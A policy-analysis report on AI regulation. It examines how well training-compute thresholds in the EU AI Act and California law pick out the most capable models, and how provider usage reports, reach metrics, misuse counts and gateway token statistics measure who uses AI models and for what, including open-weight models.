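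Extra inference helps most with mathematics, programming and other tasks where a computer can check the result, and many techniques stop improving after a few orders of magnitude more computation. Cost also limits its use. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 10,000 times the computation costs $100. Few people would pay that for everyday questions, but someone seeking a single dangerous design might. Ord similarly argues that a user with only a few important tasks can afford a very large increase on each.

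Compute thresholds work better when a developer uses extra inference during training, because the European total is meant to include it. The developer lets a model reason at length, keeps the best results and trains a new model to produce them directly. It can then repeat the process with the new model, as happened with AlphaGo Zero after every 25,000 games. Ord worries about secrecy. He reads the AI Act as requiring oversight only once a model reaches the EU market, so a company could improve an internal model many times before outsiders learned about it. In October 2025, however, he knew of no company that had made this repeated cycle work for language models.

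Ord suggests a two-part threshold for the deployment problem. The law would cover models with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training. It would also cover models above a lower amount, such as 10^24, if post-training had prepared them to use a lot of inference compute. He accepts that this would complicate the law and make the threshold less clear-cut.

The second part could also cover almost every new model above 10^24 FLOP. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) reports that both V4 models DeepSeek released in April 2026 can answer with or without extended reasoning. If most new models have this ability, 10^24 FLOP becomes the real threshold. Downstream modification is another difficulty. A company could download an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and add reasoning training using 10% as much compute. The modified model would fall under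 Ord's second part, but the added training is much too small to make the company a provider under the Commission's one-third test.

Ord's earlier paper also considers counting inference compute toward the threshold. He objects that current thresholds regulate dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how people use them. The same model could be above the threshold for a customer who pays for long reasoning and below it for everyone else.

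Epoch AI's third objection is that tools can also make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. OpenAI's o3 performs much better on some tests when it can run code or search the web, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model a stronger programmer by connecting it to other software. A safety evaluation can account for both tools and long reasoning, but only if the regulator has already selected the model for testing.

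### Compute estimates and capability scores

The table below combines capability scores from Ho and colleagues with compute estimates from Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list from mid-2025. The scores use the original scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scored 2.65. The reasoning models ran at their high settings.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Main basis for the estimate | Capability score |
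|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware and training time | 1.60 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Test scores | 1.67 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Test scores | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Test scores | 2.09 |
| o1-mini | Probably below 10^25 | Small size | 2.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Developer's remarks on cost | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Comparison with related models | 2.26 |
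| o3-mini | Probably below 10^25 | Small size | 2.29 |
| o4-mini | Probably below 10^25 | Small size | 2.47 |

The strongest model in the table, o4-mini, is probably below the EU threshold, while GPT-4 is above it and scores 0.87 points lower. By Ho and colleagues' formula, a difference of 0.87 points corresponds to completing tasks that take a person about 25 times as long. They estimate that better algorithms and data add about 0.3 points a year at constant training compute. At that rate, a developer could have gone from GPT-4's score to GPT-4.5's in about 20 months without a larger training run.

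However, Epoch AI inferred the training compute of several models from their test scores, so these estimates are not independent evidence that higher scores go with more compute. When Epoch AI checked this method on models with known totals, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so Claude 3 Opus could be below the EU threshold. The contrast between GPT-4 and o4-mini is more reliable because the estimate for GPT-4 comes from its hardware, but OpenAI has not published a compute figure for o4-mini.

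Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ widely. A comment in the forum discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* puts two open-weight models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP each, and GPT-4.5 at 100 to 200 times as much. That would be at least 3 × 10^26 FLOP, almost five times Epoch AI's estimate and well above the American threshold. Since GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-5 would count as a frontier model in California.

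There is enough information about one strong open-weight model of 2026 for a rough calculation. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters, according to Artificial Analysis, and SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^13) ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP

The estimate of V4 Pro's training compute is a minimum and leaves out post-training. Training on roughly two trillion more tokens would take the model past the EU threshold. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. A model that close to the frontier may therefore have used less than half of GPT-4's estimated training compute.

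Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot releases 2.8 trillion parameter Kimi K3* reports Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3, from July 2026, scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. The number of training tokens does not seem to be public, so K3's training compute is harder to estimate.

As of October 2026, no compute estimates appear to have been available for that year's closed frontier models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists scores on the rescaled index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but no compute figures. It is therefore unknown whether OpenAI returned to larger training runs with GPT-6, as Epoch AI had predicted.

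### Can a fixed threshold still identify the leaders?

The reasoning models released since 2024 strengthen Sara Hooker's argument that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to support fixed thresholds. Small models overtook much larger ones within about two years because of a change in training methods that legislators could hardly have anticipated when they chose thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

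The main reply is that developers use efficiency gains to build stronger models. If a better method makes training six times as efficient, a leading company can spend the same budget on a stronger model instead of building the old one for less money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year even as efficiency improved. Ord adds that models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from longer reasoning, so the most capable systems are still likely to combine both. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute.

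Finding better methods may also require large budgets. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that, historically, the most important advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. This would make it harder for a small laboratory to take the lead through better algorithms alone.

This reply fits the years from 2023 to 2025 less well. Epoch AI found that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Some of the largest runs also produced models that were not clearly the best, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. Developers may have reinvested their savings in experiments, data and inference, which would not necessarily raise the compute declared for the final run.

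A fixed threshold also stops distinguishing the leading companies as more companies train models above it. The first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Extrapolating from earlier trends, Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Compute thresholds work better in laws that aim at developers than in laws that aim at individual models. OpenAI trained both GPT-4.5 and o4-mini, so one large training run would be enough to bring the company to a regulator's attention. But the AI Act's presumption applies to each model separately, and it would miss o4-mini if Epoch AI's compute estimate is right. California's law has a similar gap because it requires release reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, even when the developer is already known.

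Identifying the leaders also doesn't answer Hooker's concern about risk, because a capability remains dangerous after the leaders have moved on. Suppose a company first reaches a dangerous capability with 10^26 FLOP. At g = 3, other developers could reproduce it with less than 10^25 FLOP after about 25 months, and the presumption in the AI Act would no longer cover their models. This would take about 15 months at g = 6 and 12 months at g = 10. If regulators test the first model properly, they have roughly that long to prepare for later models that fall below the threshold.

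## What providers' usage reports record

Training compute does not show how many people use a model or what they use it for. Most public figures on usage come from the companies that run the models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each company starts from its own server records and decides which products, accounts and messages to include, so two accurate reports can describe very different groups of users.

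### From a message to a percentage

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers OpenAI's three consumer plans at the time, Free, Plus and Pro. Suppose a nurse asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to shorten a letter to patients. Her message could appear in the study's statistics if she used one of those plans, but not if she used her hospital's enterprise plan.

The researchers counted every message sent on ChatGPT's consumer plans, and the total averaged about 2.6 billion a day in late June 2025. To learn what people wanted from ChatGPT, they randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each. The sample excluded logged-out users, people who gave their age as under 18, people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, deleted conversations, and banned or deactivated accounts.

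If the sample included the nurse's message, software removed identifying details from it, and a language model then classified it by whether it was for paid work, what it was about, and whether the user wanted information, wanted something produced or was only expressing a view. No researcher read the text. The nurse's request would probably have counted as work and as "Writing".

The researchers then combined the exact total with the estimated shares. Work messages more than tripled, from 213 million a day in June 2024 to 716 million a year later, but their share of all messages fell from 47% to 27% because other use grew faster. Someone who had only the percentages might wrongly conclude that people were using ChatGPT less at work.

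The shares come only from eligible accounts, while the total covers all consumer plans. If the excluded accounts sent a fifth of all messages, and half of those were for work, the true work share would be:

0.8 × 27% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 32%

Outsiders cannot estimate the actual gap, because they have no classified messages from the excluded accounts.

### Which products the reports cover

OpenAI now publishes regular statistics under the name Signals. Its *Signals individual data*, updated on 26 October 2026, covers messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026 on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. In the methodology for an earlier release, OpenAI acknowledged that the lack of enterprise messages probably makes business use look smaller than it is. A separate series, Enterprise Signals, tracks organisations.

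*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) covers 1 million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, and, for the first time, a large part of the traffic on the company's own API. It gives geographic figures for more than 150 countries and every US state, but only for Claude.ai. Readers can therefore compare how much Canadians and Indians used the chatbot, but not how much companies in the two countries built on the API.

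*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026, was Google's first study of this kind. It used 14.65 million interactions from the Gemini app, AI Mode (a conversational form of Google search) and the Gemini API. Iscenko and colleagues could not analyse the content of paid API requests, which include companies' use through Google Cloud, and had only counts of those requests by country. The study also leaves out AI Overviews (the generated summaries in Google's search results), which more than 2.5 billion people use.

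| Series | Period | Sample | Products covered | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and colleagues | August 2025 | 1 million Claude.ai conversations, plus API traffic | Claude.ai Free and Pro; Anthropic's own API | Claude sold through other companies' platforms |
| Chatterji and colleagues | May 2024 to June 2025 | About 1.1 million messages, one per conversation | ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Business, Enterprise and Education plans; the API; several groups of consumer accounts |
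| OpenAI's Signals individual data | July 2024 to September 2026 | A sample of messages | ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus and Pro | Accounts that organisations manage; the API |
| Iscenko and colleagues | 6 to 19 April 2026 | 14.65 million interactions | Gemini app, AI Mode, unpaid Gemini API | Content of paid API requests; AI Overviews, Workspace, Translate and other products |

Google's sample is the largest but covers only two weeks in April. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which uses conversations that volunteers donated, found that questions about schoolwork fall by half over the winter break. Two weeks are therefore a weak basis for estimating each topic's share of usage over a year.

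*AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's M365 Copilot, drew its main sample of 105,000 conversations from business users around the world. It excluded schools and universities. It also excluded data under Microsoft's EU Data Boundary restrictions, so it may contain little information about European offices.

These choices can change the conclusions. Chatterji and colleagues found that only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned computer programming, compared with 33% of work-related conversations in an earlier study of Claude. Part of the difference arises because the ChatGPT figure is a share of all messages, not just work-related ones. Programming could make up at most about 16% of ChatGPT's work messages, and only if every programming message was for work. At that share, the gap shrinks from eightfold to about twofold, and the rest may reflect Claude's popularity with programmers.

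Automation is a more consequential case. In Google's data, Iscenko and colleagues found that people tried to hand over a whole task in less than 10% of conversations about non-routine cognitive work, such as creative design. They saw no evidence there that AI was about to automate white-collar work on a massive scale. But Appel and colleagues classified 77% of business use on Anthropic's API as automation, compared with about half of Claude.ai use. The two studies define automation differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, Google's data excluded paid API content and agentic coding, where companies are most likely to automate work. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that their data may under-represent professional use by large companies.

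### How software sorts the conversations

The language model that sorts the conversations also affects the result. When Anthropic replaced the model it used as a classifier, it ran the August 2025 conversations through both versions. The new one classified 49% as automation, and the old one 45%. Appel and colleagues reported that automation had for the first time overtaken "augmentation", their term for working with the model step by step. With the old classifier, automation would have led only if more than 10% of conversations fell into neither category. Automation's share rose from the previous report under both classifiers, but it may have overtaken augmentation only under the new one.

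Companies also sort usage into different categories. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all start from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, but *Where can AI be used?* (2026) found that Anthropic matches conversations to specific tasks, while the other two use broader work activities. A category such as "writing" may therefore cover a wider range of work in one report than in another.

Privacy rules remove some uses altogether. Google's software summarises each conversation, discards the full text, groups similar summaries and drops any group with fewer than ten users. If one interaction in two million concerned a particular dangerous technique, about seven would appear in a sample of 14.65 million, and the software would drop them unless it had grouped them with something more common. Such rare uses may matter a great deal to a regulator looking for early signs of misuse, although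 they hardly affect an estimate of the labour market.

Google tested its classifier on conversations that Gemini models had written about known occupations and activities, and measured how often the classifier chose the right category. Real requests are often shorter and vaguer, so a good score may overstate accuracy. Google also ran a stronger test, comparing the labels with human judgements.

### People, accounts and tokens

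A count of users is a poor measure of how much they use a model. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* notes that messages and tokens per user would show usage more fully, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of the total comes from a small group of heavy users.

Converting a share of interactions into a number of people can also mislead. Iscenko and colleagues found that 14% of conversational use was work-related. They applied that percentage to the monthly users of the Gemini app and AI Mode and estimated that between 135 million and 260 million people used them for work. But 14% of interactions need not come from 14% of people. If every user asked one work question for every six others, about 14% of interactions would be for work, but the whole user base, at least a billion people, would be using the products for work.

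International comparisons have a similar problem. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare AI use across countries, but the companies published different kinds of figures. Anthropic gave Claude use per 100,000 working-age people, OpenAI gave only each country's rank, and Microsoft gave the percentage of working-age people who used any AI website or app on a set list.

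Anthropic's 2025 report used an index instead:

usage index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of the working-age population

Suppose a country has 10% of the working-age population and accounts for 20 of 100 units of use, so its index is 2. The next year it accounts for 30 of 200 units, and its index falls to 1.5. People there used Claude 50% more, but the index fell by a quarter because use elsewhere grew faster. The index is suited to comparisons within one year, but tracking a country's growth requires the underlying totals.

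### One API account, a million people

Suppose a tutoring company builds a homework app on a provider's API. In one month, a million pupils each send ten requests, and each request uses 1,000 tokens, priced at $1 per million.

| Unit | In the model provider's records | In the tutoring company's records |
|---|---|---|
| People or accounts | 1 business account | 1,000,000 pupils |
| Requests | 10 million | 10 million |
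| Tokens | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Monthly payment for the model | $10,000 received | $10,000 paid |

If the company switches to a reasoning model that uses 5,000 tokens per request, the provider's token count and revenue rise fivefold even though the same pupils ask the same number of questions. If the price per token then falls by 80%, revenue returns to $10,000 while the token count stays at 50 billion.

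The provider may also be unable to tell what the requests are for. A question about photosynthesis could come from a pupil, a teacher or a publisher checking a textbook. If the tutoring company's servers are in Ireland and its pupils are in Spain, the requests reach the provider from Ireland, and a count of requests by country of origin would attribute the pupils' use to Ireland.

Resale can remove more detail. If the tutoring company bought access to Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, its traffic would not appear in Anthropic's figures for its own API. Amazon could identify the tutoring company, but only the tutoring company could identify the pupils. An inference gateway between Amazon and the company would add another set of partial records.

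Another study for the JRC, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), concludes that API counts probably understate how many people use a model, and that the error is hard to quantify and sometimes substantial.

### User numbers in European law

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider when deciding whether to designate a model as having systemic risk. One criterion is a high impact on the EU's internal market because of the model's reach. The Act presumes this impact once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users based in the EU. Another criterion is the number of registered end-users, but the Annex sets no threshold for it.

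Reaching 10,000 business users creates a presumption that a model meets one criterion for the strictest class. The Commission considers that criterion along with the others, so reaching the threshold does not automatically put a model in that class. The wording refers to availability, so a business that has registered but rarely uses the model could count as much as one that depends on it.

The tutoring company would count as one business user even if it had a million pupils, while ten thousand freelance translators, each with a registered business account, could be enough to trigger the presumption. The number of business users is therefore a poor estimate of how many people a model reaches. It works best as a sign that many organisations have adopted the model.

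The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law on online services, bases its threshold on the number of people who use a service. The Commission can designate a search engine or online platform as "very large" once it averages at least 45 million monthly active recipients in the EU, and the service must then assess and reduce risks to society. OpenAI's disclosures under this law show that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025 and 120.4 million in the six months to September. In late 2025 the Commission was assessing whether to designate the service.

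ChatGPT's search figure rose from just below the threshold to well above it in half a year. However, it counted users of a feature, while the AI Act classifies models. A product may use several models, each of which may also serve many other products. A regulator therefore could not use OpenAI's search figure as the number of end-users of any particular GPT model.

### The JRC proposal for measuring reach

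Röttger and colleagues propose measuring each model's reach, which they define as the number of people who interact with it directly, for example by writing to a chatbot or uploading a document for analysis. They exclude people who only read an article that a model wrote, because counting them would include almost every internet user in the reach of the major models.

The researchers are mainly concerned with bias. If a model slants its answers on a political question, the effect on one person may be small, but the slant could shift public debate when millions receive similar answers. The model doesn't need to be especially capable to have this effect. They consider harms from wide use less severe than the catastrophes people fear from the most capable models, but almost certain to be happening already.

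Under their proposal, the company that makes the model available to users would report the count, whether or not it developed the model. Each month it would submit up to three numbers per model:

- registered users who sent more than N requests through a website or app
- unique internet addresses that sent more than N requests without registering
- API users who made more than N requests

Regulators would still have to choose N, the minimum. Röttger and colleagues want it above one, to leave out people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. Regulators would add up the numbers from all companies offering the model.

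In the homework example, the model provider would report one API user and the tutoring company would report a million app users. The total of 1,000,001 is almost exactly right. The method works because the tutoring company also reports, and it would fail if the company did not know which model it was using or did not know it had to report.

The researchers suggest exempting small companies by setting a reporting threshold in the thousands of users, counted across all of a company's general-purpose models. They expect this would leave hundreds of companies in scope. A company that crossed the threshold would keep reporting until it showed that it had fallen below it. The threshold at which a model's reach counts towards systemic risk would be much higher, perhaps in the millions of users per model. Because nobody knows how users are currently distributed, regulators could collect reports for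 several months before setting either threshold.

The reporting threshold could leave out many people who use a model through small companies. If the threshold were 1,000 users, for example, and 2,000 companies each served 900 people with the same model, the total would omit all 1.8 million of their users. Röttger and colleagues expect a few companies to serve most users, which would make such an undercount unlikely for closed models. An undercount is more plausible for open-weight models that many small companies host themselves.

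Double counting, by contrast, inflates the number of users. A person who uses the same model through a chatbot, an employer's assistant and a shopping app could count three times. The researchers expect the effect to be negligible, but they wrote before companies had reported any such numbers. To prevent double counting, companies would have to match users' identities, which would create a privacy problem.

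The result also depends on what counts as one model. Suppose the systemic-risk threshold is 1 million EU users, and a product has 3 million, split evenly among four versions. Each version has 750,000 users, which is below the threshold. If the versions share a pre-training run and the regulator treats them as one model, as the Commission's lifecycle approach suggests, that model has 3 million users and exceeds the threshold.

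Röttger and colleagues reject surveys for this purpose partly because people rarely know which model version they are using. They also reject public signs of popularity such as downloads and news coverage, which do not show how many people use a model in a given month. The remaining source is providers' own reports, though the researchers do not address whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand them every month.

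Classifying a model by its reach would also impose some duties designed for other dangers, such as protecting the model's weights against theft, which does nothing about political bias. Röttger and colleagues conclude from the third draft of the EU's code of practice for these models that most duties are general enough to help. For example, a provider could include tests for bias in the risk report it already has to prepare.

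### Reports of misuse

Providers also publish accounts of fraud, cyberattacks and other abuse that they have found on their services. These figures depend on how hard a provider looks as well as on how much misuse occurs:

detected misuse = actual misuse × share detected

Suppose 10,000 accounts break a provider's rules in one year and it finds 5% of them, so it bans 500. The next year only 8,000 accounts break the rules, but better software finds 20%, and the provider bans 1,600. Bans more than triple while misuse falls by a fifth. If a provider dismissed its investigators, bans could fall while misuse rose. Comparing two companies' bans is just as risky, because the one with more bans may have the better detection team.

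According to the newsletter *Anthropic Accuses DeepSeek of Stealing Models Through 24,000 Fake Accounts*, Anthropic says that three Chinese AI companies created about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and sent more than 16 million queries to train their own models on the answers. That is roughly 670 queries per account. Here too, the number of cases depends on whether the unit is the company, the account or the query. Until Anthropic identified the accounts, they would have looked like thousands of separate customers.

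Usage statistics can also exclude banned accounts, as the sample used by Chatterji and colleagues does. Undetected misuse stays in the data, where a request for help with a fraudulent email may count as "Writing" like a request for help with any other email. Combining a company's misuse report with its usage report would therefore not give a full account of harmful use.

A more useful figure would be the abuse rate in a random sample of accounts, reviewed under the same rules each year. If investigators found 20 abusive accounts among 100,000, the estimated rate would be 0.02%, plus or minus about 0.01 percentage points at 95% confidence. The review would still miss well-disguised abuse, but hiring more enforcement staff would not change the trend.

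### Can outsiders check the figures?

Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, says there is "no independent source to corroborate" the companies' reports (Guo, *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, MIT Technology Review, August 2026). Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public collection of 24,521 conversations from 2023 to 2025 that about 5,000 users of 52 models agreed to share.

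The Observatory lets researchers study several companies' models with one method, but it is too small and too selective to confirm a company's totals. In June 2025, ChatGPT alone handled more messages each second than the Observatory has conversations in total. People who agree to share their conversations may also avoid certain subjects or use AI differently from those who refuse.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent usage reports by OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic content, although journalists and earlier research have documented plenty of it. The companies may have included it in a broader category such as content creation. If so, the totals could be right, but readers would learn nothing about erotic use, which concerns regulators of minors' access or emotional dependence.

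Companies also choose which questions to study. Forlini (2026) observed in *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question* that OpenAI's August 2026 report on ChatGPT in business leaves out whether companies earn a return on what they spend. Google is more explicit about this limit, with Iscenko and colleagues stating that a completed conversation does not show that the user saved time or achieved anything.

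Comparing companies' data partly checks its accuracy. Murugan and colleagues estimated how much of each country's work AI could speed up, and found that this predicted the national figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft fairly well. Broadly similar countries therefore rank high in all three companies' data, but income and the share of white-collar jobs explain nearly all of that agreement. Rich countries would probably rank high in all three even if each company's totals were off by a factor of two.

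The companies have a serious reason not to publish the conversations themselves. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and these details may identify them even after their names are removed. OpenAI (2026) presents Signals as a way to give policymakers timely evidence while protecting privacy, since AI use is growing faster than traditional economic statistics can track. Google's *Understanding the AI economy* argues similarly for releasing aggregate data. Without these releases, the public would know much less about how people use the largest services.

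At the 2026 India AI Impact Summit, several companies also promised to publish anonymised, aggregated usage statistics before the next summit. More statistics would help researchers compare products, but the companies would still decide what to include.

Some checks are possible without compromising users' privacy. OpenAI has published most of the instructions its classifiers used, so researchers can test them on public conversations, but they cannot check whether OpenAI drew the sample as described. An auditor could do that inside the company's systems by redrawing the sample and confirming the exclusions, then releasing only the resulting percentages. Chatterji and colleagues already matched messages with users' occupations in a secure environment that released only aggregates. Such an audit could confirm the provider's figures for its own service but could not count requests that never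 reached the provider's servers.

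## Open-weight models and the use no provider sees

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run their own copies, so the developer's records cover only part of the model's use. Whether anyone can count the rest depends mostly on where the copies run.

### Where the copies run

A company that wants to use one of DeepSeek's models has three options. It can send requests to DeepSeek's own API, where DeepSeek can count them just as OpenAI counts requests to its GPT models. It can pay a hosting company that runs a copy of the model, and then the host has a record of the requests but DeepSeek does not. Or it can download the weights and run the model on its own computers. The only outside trace may then be one download from Hugging Face, or there may be none if the company copied the files from someone else.

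| Where the model runs | What the developer can count | What a hosting company can count | Who can find out what people use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | Accounts, requests and tokens | Nothing | The developer, in part |
| A hosting company's servers | At most the host's download | Accounts, requests and tokens | The host, in part |
| The user's own computers | At most a download | Nothing | Only the user |

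Hosted use is hard to add up because so many companies may run the same model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied requests through AI Ping, a Chinese platform that listed 29 hosting companies in late 2025. Twenty-three of them offered DeepSeek-V3.1. To total that model's hosted use, a regulator would need figures from all 23 and from any hosts outside the platform. The name may not reliably identify the model either, since a host can compress or fine-tune a model and still sell it under the original name.

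Local use leaves much less data to collect. According to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), a Hungarian report on a Financial Times article, the American telephone company AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day and runs about 40% of its AI workload on open models. If that percentage refers to tokens, that is 18 billion a day. AT&T wants to reach 70% within a year, or 31.5 billion at the same volume. Some of this work may run on rented servers, where a host would have a record of it, but the public knows about the rest only because an AT&T executive voluntarily disclosed it.

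AT&T's main reason for using open-weight models is cost. Digital Realty, which operates data centres, built an internal chat service on open-weight models and never sends customer data to closed models outside the company. If other companies also move their confidential work to open-weight models first, providers' records will increasingly consist of less sensitive conversations.

Individuals can run models locally too. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, an article on mozilla.ai's blog, points out that many small models run on ordinary processors and consumer graphics chips. Such local use doesn't appear in the records of a hosting company or an inference gateway, a service that passes users' requests to many models and providers.

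### OpenRouter's 100 trillion tokens

OpenRouter is a gateway to more than 300 models from over 60 providers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mainly from November 2024 to November 2025. All five authors work for OpenRouter or the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

The researchers had the model, provider, time and number of input and output tokens for each request, but not its text. Open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens in the data by late 2025. Chinese open-weight models accounted for much of the growth, rising from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. They averaged 13% over the year, about the same as open-weight models from the rest of the world.

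OpenRouter used a Google text classifier to sort about 0.25% of requests by use. Coding and creative roleplay stood out. The roleplay category combines role-playing games, adult content and other creative dialogue, so its size does not show how much of the traffic was erotic.

The task figures have other weaknesses. They begin only in May 2025 and come from customers who agreed to the analysis in return for a discount. The classifier used at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. Many apps put their own standing instructions there, so some labels may describe the app better than the user's request.

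OpenRouter determines users' locations from customers' billing details. If a company in Singapore pays for AI use by staff in four countries, all their tokens count as Singaporean. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge this problem but consider billing details more reliable than the location data attached to requests.

They also call OpenRouter a representative view of how people use language models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Hugging Face downloads, rejects OpenRouter as a measure because its users and models are limited and its figures favour models that have no API elsewhere. This objection seems justified. A company that only wants GPT can buy access from OpenAI directly, but one that wants to compare several hosts of an open-weight model has more reason to use a gateway. Open-weight models' one-third share on OpenRouter is therefore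 probably higher than their share of all hosted use. Counting local use, which is nearly all open-weight, would raise their overall share by an unknown amount.

### Vercel's gateway

Vercel, which provides tools for building and running websites and apps, publishes monthly figures from its own gateway. *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models rose from 11% of tokens in April 2026 to 29% in June, while accounting for less than 4% of spending. The next report, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), gives their July shares as 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending.

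Later monthly figures come from secondary sources. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* covers August, and Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, covers September. The last column below compares the average price of open-weight and closed tokens, calculated from the two shares.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Open-weight price as a fraction of closed price | Source |
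|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% | Under about a third | Vercel |
| June | 29% | Under 4% | About a tenth | Vercel |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | About a sixth | Vercel |
| August | 56% | 14% | About an eighth | TechCentral.ie |
| September | 71% | 23% | About an eighth | Banyan Hill |

A higher figure for August, 62%, is the share on a single day, 22 August, which was a record at the time, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Daily shares are easy to mistake for monthly ones because Vercel's public leaderboards show the most recent day by default, as its *AI Gateway Leaderboards* explains. Vercel also revises earlier months, which may be why TechCentral.ie puts April at 13% instead of 11%.

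Vercel's open-weight shares of tokens and spending for June and July count only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, four Chinese companies that serve their own models through the gateway. The shares understate open-weight use because they leave out models such as Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. All the counted requests go to the model's own developer, which can record them. The rise from 11% to 36% therefore reflects a move from American providers to Chinese ones, and is not evidence that use moved where no provider could see it.

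OpenRouter, by contrast, counts a model as open if its weights are publicly available, regardless of who runs it, so its one-third share and Vercel's 36% measure different things.

Use of closed models can grow even as their share of tokens falls. On Vercel's gateway, their share fell from 71% in June to 64% in July, but total tokens grew by 59%, so the number of tokens they handled rose by about 43%. The number handled by open-weight models roughly doubled, as their share rose from 29% to 36%.

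### Tokens, spending and customers

Token share shows which models do the most processing. It gives the most weight to uses that consume a lot of text, such as software agents that read whole files at every step. On Vercel's gateway, Moonshot's July 2026 model, Kimi K3, used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor because customers mostly gave it long agent tasks.

Spending share gives some indication of which work customers consider worth paying extra for. In July, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens for coding, while Anthropic received more than four fifths of the money. Vercel calculates spending from published list prices, but customers with private discounts may pay less. The figures also do not show whether an expensive answer was worth its price.

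In June, about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers used an open-weight model from any provider in production. Open-weight models processed 71% of tokens in September, but in Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* for mid-November, none of the ten models used by the most teams came from the four open-weight companies in the token count. A fairly small number of teams may account for much of the token volume, although many teams may each use a different open-weight model.

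Spending data from other sources also suggest narrower adoption. Ramp, an expense-tracking company, found that 6.1% of its AI-buying customers paid for model-serving platforms, which give access to open-weight and Chinese models, in July 2026, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). In the same month, open-weight models accounted for 8.6% of spending and 36% of tokens on Vercel's gateway. Ramp and Vercel have different customers, but even within one customer base, the share of customers paying for these platforms could be much lower than open-weight models' share of tokens.

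Prices also allow a rough estimate of how much cheap models reduce spending. In August, closed models accounted for 44% of Vercel's tokens and 86% of spending. If customers had paid the closed models' average price for the other 56% of tokens, total spending would have been about 95% higher. This is an upper limit on the saving, because many customers would have bought fewer tokens at the higher price or chosen a cheaper closed model. The estimate also assumes both kinds of model need the same number of tokens for the same job.

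No such calculation is possible for local use. A company that runs a model on its own computers pays for chips, electricity and staff, which are often shared with other work, and there is no price per token to observe.

### How much of the market uses a gateway?

Vercel's gateway handles more than 100 trillion tokens a month, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. OpenRouter handles about 250 trillion, according to an estimate in Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day, or about 1.4 trillion a month, so one large company can process more than 1% as much as Vercel's whole gateway.

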